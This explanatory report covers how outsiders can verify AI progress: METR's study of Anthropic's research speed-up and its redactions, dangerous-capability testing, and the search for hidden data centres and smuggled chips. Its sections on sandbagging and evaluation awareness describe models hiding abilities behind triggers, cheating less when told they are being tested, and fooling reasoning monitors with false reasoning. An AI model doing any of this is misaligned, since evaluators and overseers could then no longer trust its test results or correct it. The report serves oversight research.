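Employees reported a more dramatic effect in informal Slack polls, where those using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do because they still have to wait for experiments and for each other.

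METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours checkable tasks, the analysis gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if further automation is already speeding up research again, or because the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

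These figures show roughly how much progress can go unseen before a release. When the study ended, Anthropic had held back the first of the three models for about three months or more. At 1.9 times the old rate, three months of work produces nearly as much progress as six months used to. Anthropic released other models in the meantime, so the gap between its best private and public models may have been smaller. But if a company's research speeds up and its release schedule doesn't, its unreleased models will be further ahead of its public ones.

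### What readers must take on trust

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed a detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how much METR could publish about its more detailed estimates of acceleration. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

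As a result, readers can verify very little themselves. The figure of 1.9 depends partly on the scores of models that nobody outside can test. Readers also have to take METR's word that training compute wasn't the cause and that no serious bottleneck was in sight. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Anthropic says it removed passages because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to withhold some kinds of evidence, such as a document showing which methods made research more efficient, because publishing it could spread the acceleration that METR is worried about. But outsiders can't see the removed passages, so they can't tell how many contained that kind of evidence.

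An earlier case suggests that Anthropic sometimes redacts more than it needs to. The company had its Mythos 5 model check a draft of its August risk report for omissions and excessive redactions, with access to internal documents and Slack channels. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticized the complete removal of an incident it rated among the most informative about model alignment, and recommended printing an abstracted version instead. A company's own model can't replace an independent reader, but Anthropic did publish the criticism.

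The August report also shows how much can depend on access to the private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before because its tests no longer captured further improvement. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true factor above 2 plausible.

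METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but a reader who took it to mean 1.3 could not have discovered the mistake.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case, and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. METR itself is more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The redacted pages may therefore be no more alarming than the published ones. There is a case for a subpoena either way, since legislators could check METR's reasoning for themselves without publishing the details.

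In the November study, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR should have more freedom under its separate October agreement with Anthropic, which limits redactions to a few narrow categories. METR's first reports under that agreement will show whether readers see more of the evidence.

### A company that refuses

Anthropic invited METR in, began the work with it earlier in the year, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, and provided most of the data METR asked for. Anthropic also had reasons to want the acceleration known. Its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to investors, who might like to hear that its models were improving quickly. A company that wanted to hide the same acceleration could have chosen not to invite anyone.

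Outsiders would then have its released models, its system cards and whatever employees leaked. California officials might also have a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Researchers could put the released models on an index and might notice a jump, but they would be stuck in the same argument they had over Mythos Preview. If the company also cut back on releases, as Stix and colleagues thought companies might, the public trend would flatten, and outsiders could mistake accelerating research for a slowdown.

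The refusal would be weak evidence of anything, because no US law yet requires a company to let evaluators study the pace of its research, and an innocent company could reasonably worry about staff time, trade secrets or leaks. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. It believes neither exposed sensitive information, but in one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

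Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before they start using a highly advanced model in-house, and share the critical information with selected staff and government agencies. Officials would then have information about the model even if the company never released it. But a company that wanted to hide its progress could ignore the recommendation.

The November study covers only Anthropic, and METR has published nothing comparable about OpenAI, Google or Meta. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, which found several new vulnerabilities. That test examined whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model, not how fast its models are improving. The public therefore has a rough estimate for the one company that volunteered, and no good way to know whether its rivals' unreleased models are further ahead.

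## Can tests reveal abilities that a developer understates?

An evaluator with access to a model, as METR had at four companies, can test the model on tasks instead of relying on the developer's description. Testing is a good way to show that a model has a dangerous capability. It is much harder to show that a model lacks one, which is what outsiders need to know when they suspect a developer of understating what its model can do.

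### From a threat to a threshold

Evaluators start with a threat, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They can't safely test the threat itself, so they choose tasks that require similar skills. They then try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They may try different instructions, give the model software tools, allow it many attempts, use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or train it further. Finally, they score the results and compare them with the developer's capability threshold.

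That comparison can take a lot of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of one biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

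A numerical threshold doesn't always settle whether a model has reached it either. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research progress. It estimated that Mythos 5.2 raised the pace to 1.88 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that the day after the release, the company told investors it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models.

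### Why a low score proves little

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that solves a hard task unaided must be able to do it. A model that fails may be too weak, but the evaluators may also have elicited its abilities poorly, or someone may be concealing what it can do. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound, and suggests that a treaty regime might do better to allow only approved models to run on chips than to try to ban every dangerous one.

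Concealment weakens the evidence that a low test score provides. Suppose a harmless model always gets a low score, while a dangerous model gets one 20% of the time if its developer cooperates with the evaluators and 90% of the time if the developer conceals its abilities. A low score is then five times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one if the developer cooperates, but only about 1.1 times as probable if the developer conceals the model's abilities, so in that case it is almost no evidence that the model is harmless.

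Outsiders can also underestimate a model when nobody means to mislead them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both are the same underlying model, but the public version, Fable, has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how such safeguards interfered with independent tests of the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered the prompts that the safeguards flagged, and evaluators had to search separate logs to identify those prompts. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on the weaker model, but either way the score partly measured the safeguards.

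### A model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far test results trail the truth. It places all dangers on a single scale and uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | A level of danger |
| y_t | The true level that AI systems have reached at time t |
| ŷ | The evaluators' estimate, which is the highest level their tests have detected |
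| r(y) | Test sensitivity, the rate at which the tests detect abilities around level y |
| y* | The danger threshold |

The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between y and the true level. The more good tests there are in that range, the less likely it is that every one of them misses. If sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the chance that the evaluators have noticed a threshold crossing becomes:

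chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−k × (y_t − y*))

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative, because the tests understate the danger, and it soon settles at about −1/k.

For example, suppose the threshold is 5 and AI systems have reached 7. With weak tests (k = 0.5), there is a 63% chance that the evaluators have noticed the crossing, and their average estimate is about 5.1. With tests four times as sensitive (k = 2), the chance rises to 98% and the average estimate to 6.5.

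Bova and colleagues also let the danger rise by one level per period, up to level 10. When the evaluators noticed the crossing, they were about 1.5 periods late with the weak tests and 0.5 late with the better ones. When the tests became sparse above level 6, where sensitivity fell to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose from just under 10% to about 40% for the weak tests, and from almost nothing to about 10% for the better ones.

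These numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to estimate the sensitivity of real evaluations, and their model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. The model is still useful for thinking about concealment. They expect sensitivity to fall at high levels of danger if AI systems have an incentive to underperform at those levels. Estimates might then be accurate for a long time and start to lag behind the true level of danger just as it becomes serious.

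### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether a developer arranges it or a model does it on its own. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might hold back if it recognises that showing a dangerous ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from holding back on safety work, such as checking code for security flaws. A developer could also cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example if it tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppresses it.

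There is little evidence that this has happened in real tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, searched data from its past tests of many models for overt signs of sandbagging. It found none, though it did find some "soft refusals" and some models that recognised they were being tested. That is mildly reassuring, but a competent sandbagger wouldn't leave overt signs.

### The auditing game

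The institute staged a contest to find out how well investigators can catch a skilled sandbagger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed like a much weaker model unless a hidden trigger was present. The trigger let the red team prove that the models still had the abilities. Cedar underperformed on many subjects, and Oak only on cybersecurity puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

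A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models had hidden abilities. For the first 160 person-hours, it could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it runs). For another 80 person-hours, it could also train the models.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbaggers caught | 1 of 2 (Oak) | 1 of 2 (Cedar) |
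| Honest models wrongly accused | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Taken at face value, the results give an accusation a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 in the first phase and 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75 in the second, so an accused model was slightly more likely to be honest than before the accusation. But the sample is tiny, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't support general estimates of detection or false-alarm rates. The rules may also have made the blue team overconfident, because it had to be at least 90% sure of a sandbagger to win. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one sandbagger, grew suspicious of the other and accused no honest models.

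Reading the models' answers helped little in the main game, since Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The blue team also wrongly suspected an honest model, which was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. They expected it to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when it wasn't. Trying different prompts mostly misled the blue team too, because it often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbaggers.

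Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, did better. They gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but harmless habits also triggered high readings, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results. The probes failed altogether on Oak.

Training worked best. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer from the test and measured how much it improved. This restored all of Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time before trying it on Oak's cybersecurity puzzles, but later analysis showed that it would have worked there too. However, honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, and the blue team continued to accuse it of hiding ability.

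An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can accept those false alarms, because the higher score is a better estimate of the model's ability whether or not it was sandbagging. False alarms matter more if the evaluator wants to show that someone cheated. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that training may not be feasible for messy, open-ended tasks, where perfect answers are hard to demonstrate. It also notes that outside evaluators don't always have permission to train the models they test. And a model that the red team trained to underperform may be easier to unlock than one that learned to sandbag in some other way.

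### Newer detection methods

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a way to recover a model's hidden abilities without any training, by adjusting its internal activity to match that of a version that does not hide them. This worked as well as training in the models tested, but an evaluator facing a dishonest developer may not have such a version.

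Probes remain unreliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that their performance varies between models and that they generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reviews two other approaches. Researchers can add random noise to a model's weights, which should lower its test scores. If a score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted a mechanism that made the model underperform. Monitors can read the model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, but in one study frontier models got past such monitors 16–36% of the time by writing false reasoning.

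### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags on its own must first notice that it is being tested, and recent models are getting better at that. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

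Anthropic also looked inside its models for awareness of being evaluated that they might not express. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, its analysis connected internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't correct for it.

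A small outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

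Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which openly stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) answered benchmark questions, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently tell most tests from real use, but that this only modestly affected its behaviour.

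Most of these findings concern how models behave rather than how capable they are. A model that cheats less when it suspects a test may still do its best on a biology exam. To measure hidden ability, an evaluator could ask the same questions in two ways. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with harmless questions, adding a note to one set that describes the questions as a dangerous-capability evaluation. The questions are equally hard, so a lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, though the method works only if the model believes the note.

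Evaluators also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that companies' system cards typically count the times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model notices tests and conceals its reasoning. If it does both badly, evaluators have more reason to trust its low scores, at least when the developer is honest.

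### What different kinds of access allow

How much an evaluator can conclude depends heavily on what the developer allows.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a low score then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Set tasks and vary the prompts | Very little if the developer or model may be concealing ability |
| Reasoning records | Look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and mentions of a test | Somewhat more, unless the reasoning is false or the model sandbags without reasoning about it |
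| Fine-tuning | Train the model on correct answers and test it again | Much more, for tasks with clear answers |
| Weights and activations | Use probes, add noise and compare the model with an honest version | The most when combined with fine-tuning, though probes alone raise false alarms |

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its reasoning. They suggest giving evaluators full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning, when it is a step change from earlier models or when the decision to release it depends on the results. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the developer decides in practice what is appropriate.

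Companies have some good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even limited data from inside a model can reveal its size and architecture, and that an evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. But a company can let evaluators train and examine a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. The auditing game suggests that fine-tuning through such an interface would be especially worthwhile.

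Limited time also restricts what tests can reveal. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the blue team in the auditing game spent 240 person-hours on five models and still didn't finish.

An evaluator also needs to know which model it is testing. Baker and colleagues treat identifying the models that a developer actually used as a large part of verification, because a test result is informative only if it comes from the right model. The tested and released models can differ even when the developer is honest. Mowshowitz reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, which would tend to overstate the danger of the released model. A dishonest developer would prefer that evaluators test a weaker model than the one it actually uses.

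### Unexplained gains as a sign of forbidden research

Tests could also help enforce an agreement like the one Scher considers, which would combine a research ban with limits on compute. If everyone complied, models should largely stop improving. Inspectors would test each new model for gains beyond what the permitted compute, data and methods should have produced. The method is useful where governments won't accept closer monitoring, because inspectors need to see the finished model but not the work that went into it.

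The comparison depends on an accurate prediction, and such predictions are still poor. For example, inspectors might expect a new model to gain 3 points on a capability index, give or take 4, and then see it gain 6. The extra 3 points could come from forbidden research, or the prediction could have been a little low. Evaluators might also have become better at elicitation and found abilities that earlier tests would have missed. Inspectors could limit that problem by retesting older models with the new techniques.

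Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, could hide a real gain in ability, and Scher notes that evaluators lack techniques that work reliably on models that recognise tests. A developer that had broken the agreement would have a strong incentive to make its new model look like the old one. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the gain if they could fine-tune the model.

These tests work only if inspectors have the model. An agreement could require known companies to hand over new models before using them widely, but a secret project would not submit its models.

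## Can a hidden data centre be found?

A project that never submits its models to inspectors still needs chips, a building, electricity and cooling, and someone outside the project can usually observe each of these. But ordinary businesses' sites need the same things, and a small hidden site resembles more of them than a large one does.

### The physical trail

A search for a hidden data centre can start with the chips, since, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These firms know what they ship, chip designers such as Nvidia know their direct customers, and customs officers can check export papers. But an order for a secret project might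 look just like one from a small cloud company, and each resale makes the chips harder to trace from the original records.

Many people can observe a data centre's construction, including contractors, neighbours, local permit offices and anyone who buys satellite pictures. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is long enough to photograph them many times. Until the equipment arrives, observers could mistake the building for a warehouse or a factory. Even afterwards, it could be an ordinary data centre rather than one built for AI, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use as of 2024.

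A large site's electricity supplier and grid operator will notice its demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the draw of a 1-gigawatt site to that of about a million US homes. Smaller clusters are much less conspicuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as about 5,500 homes, and a factory or a cryptocurrency mine could easily use that much. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which infrared cameras on satellites, aircraft or drones can pick up. The heat shows that a building is in operation but doesn't identify what is running inside.

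Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If this continues, a 10 MW facility will hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years (10,000 × 1.6³) and be no easier to find.

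Small sites also make the base-rate problem worse. As an invented example, suppose analysts search 1,000 large buildings, 5 of which hide AI chips, using a method that detects 80% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings. They would find 4 hidden sites and get about 50 false alarms, which inspectors could work through. If they had to search 20,000 smaller buildings, again with 5 hidden sites, they would get about 1,000 false alarms for the same 4 finds.

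### From cooling fans to chip counts

Outsiders can find some AI data centres without special access, as Epoch AI's public directory shows. Its *Methodology* explains that most leads come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

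Analysts look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They also use permits to learn more about a site. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

Cooling equipment is especially useful because its capacity has to roughly match the heat that the computers produce. From the type of cooling unit, the number and width of its fans and its floor area, Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It then calculates:

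IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

Suppose a building has 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.1 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. Its IT power is then 100 MW. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and other equipment brings the total to 1.74 times that, a factor Epoch AI uses for many servers, the building can support about 57,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that is roughly the same as 140,000 H100s.

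The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a building estimated at 100 MW probably has a capacity between about 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. When nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, which makes the chip count more uncertain.

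Comparing several sources helps. For the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check on permits and company publications, because pictures show what a company has built so far, while permits show what it planned.

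### Known buildings, unknown users

Epoch AI covered about 15% of frontier AI chips in late 2025. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites, and by 3 December it covered 46%. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, because both the compute at each site and the world total are estimates.

Epoch AI's leads come mostly from publicity, which a covert project would avoid, so 46% is not the chance of finding a hidden data centre. Most of the other 54% probably isn't deliberately hidden, since Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites and usually leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute, and that many local governments don't put permits online. Some standard Amazon buildings also have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

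The method works in China when researchers know where to look. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site's computing capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Huawei was not hiding the site, so the estimate is little evidence of how well researchers would do against a developer that was hiding one.

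Even a well-measured data centre may have unknown users. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. This is a big gap, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, and the details of those deals are often secret. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

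Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes an attempt to fill the gap for five leading developers, using power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. This approach can improve the figures for well-known companies, but it can't reveal an unknown customer.

### Following chips from the factory

Governments could track each AI chip from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could register chips as they are made, count them again where they are installed, and use cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this approach, partly because AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 factories. A rule about buildings would also bring inspectors to sensitive government data centres that may contain no AI chips.

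New chips could also help prove their location. A chip would send signed replies to requests from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away. The chip would need strong protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted its secret signing key could fake its location.

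Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the supply of new chips, in the worst case by halting production. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement began.

That one search would be hard because companies have already sold so many chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips, more than a fifth of those it counted, to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and the other 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most are probably used for ordinary work, but an inspector would have to find them to be sure.

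Baker and colleagues also treat satellite pictures and suppliers' records as supplements to stronger checks. They expect custody records and whistleblower programmes to remain useful even if a project spreads its chips over many fairly small sites. A developer that goes to unusual lengths to hide a building from satellites may need specialist contractors, and they too could reveal it.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

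Smuggling despite US export controls gives some idea of how chip tracking can fail. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

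The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If they detect 80%, finding 100 chips implies that 125 were smuggled, but if they detect only 10%, it implies 1,000. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI used a range of 10–80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

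The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how many chips each might sell, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. It gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Earlier estimates were lower but had similarly wide ranges. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both roughly agree with Epoch AI's estimate, but the agreement is less reassuring because the three are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its model of sellers on CNAS's model.

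In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. A chip register could catch discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any of the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

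Smuggled chips also don't necessarily go to hidden AI projects. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many buyers probably had ordinary commercial reasons. Some planned to use restricted chips fairly openly. According to The Decoder, a Bloomberg investigation found plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The project documents gave no source for the chips. Still, if hundreds of thousands of chips can leave the legal supply chain, a determined state could probably collect enough for a secret project.

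Renting chips abroad leaves even less for a chip tracker to detect, because the chips stay where the register lists them and the customer uses them from another country. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate, noting in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed them.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres entirely. The rule gives officials a reason to ask who is renting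 the chips, but they will still depend heavily on data centres knowing who their customers really are. It is too early to tell how well that works.

### How much could stay hidden

Estimates of what could stay hidden under a serious international agreement are much more speculative. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, assuming governments are willing to inspect supply chains and data centres thoroughly. These might be chips that owners hid before the agreement, or gaming chips pooled for AI work. The researcher expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

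AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. It describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". One branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million then in the world.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% seems to be a share of one country's chips, because 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million. The scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain about them.

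| Figure | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 46% of world AI compute | Sites in Epoch AI's directory, December 2026 | Measurements of buildings, compared with an estimated world total |
| Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Alleged diversion of chips to China through 2025 | A count of allegations, mostly unproven in court |
| 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | All smuggling to China through 2025 | A model that depends on a judgment about the detection rate |
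| 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | Unmonitored chips under a future agreement | One researcher's guess |
| About 500,000 H100-equivalents | A covert project in 2029 | An assumption in a scenario |

A small share of the world's compute can still be a large amount. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a leading US developer, had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have about three-quarters as much. The project would fill about six sites like Huawei's at Horinger, or 50 sites of 10 MW if it used H100s. *Introducing Plan A* reports that such a project would probably need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that depends partly on how many new research ideas it gets from outside.

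### When less compute is enough

All these searches work best if dangerous AI needs a lot of chips in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how distributed training, which splits a training run between distant data centres, could weaken that assumption. A developer that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. If this cost 30% more than using a single site, a state could easily afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, though with very fast connections between them. But using more sites would involve more builders, suppliers and staff who might talk.

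Legal thresholds based on compute can also miss developers at or near the frontier. California's SB 53, for example, would not apply to a developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

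By a rough calculation, a single site near the lower limit of reliable satellite detection could train a model that requires 10^26 operations. If chips run at 40% of the peak speed that Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent, the training run would occupy about 16,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 10,000 for about five months.

But that covers only the training run, not the experiments needed to develop the method, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A hidden project would also need methods as good as Anthropic's, which are secret.

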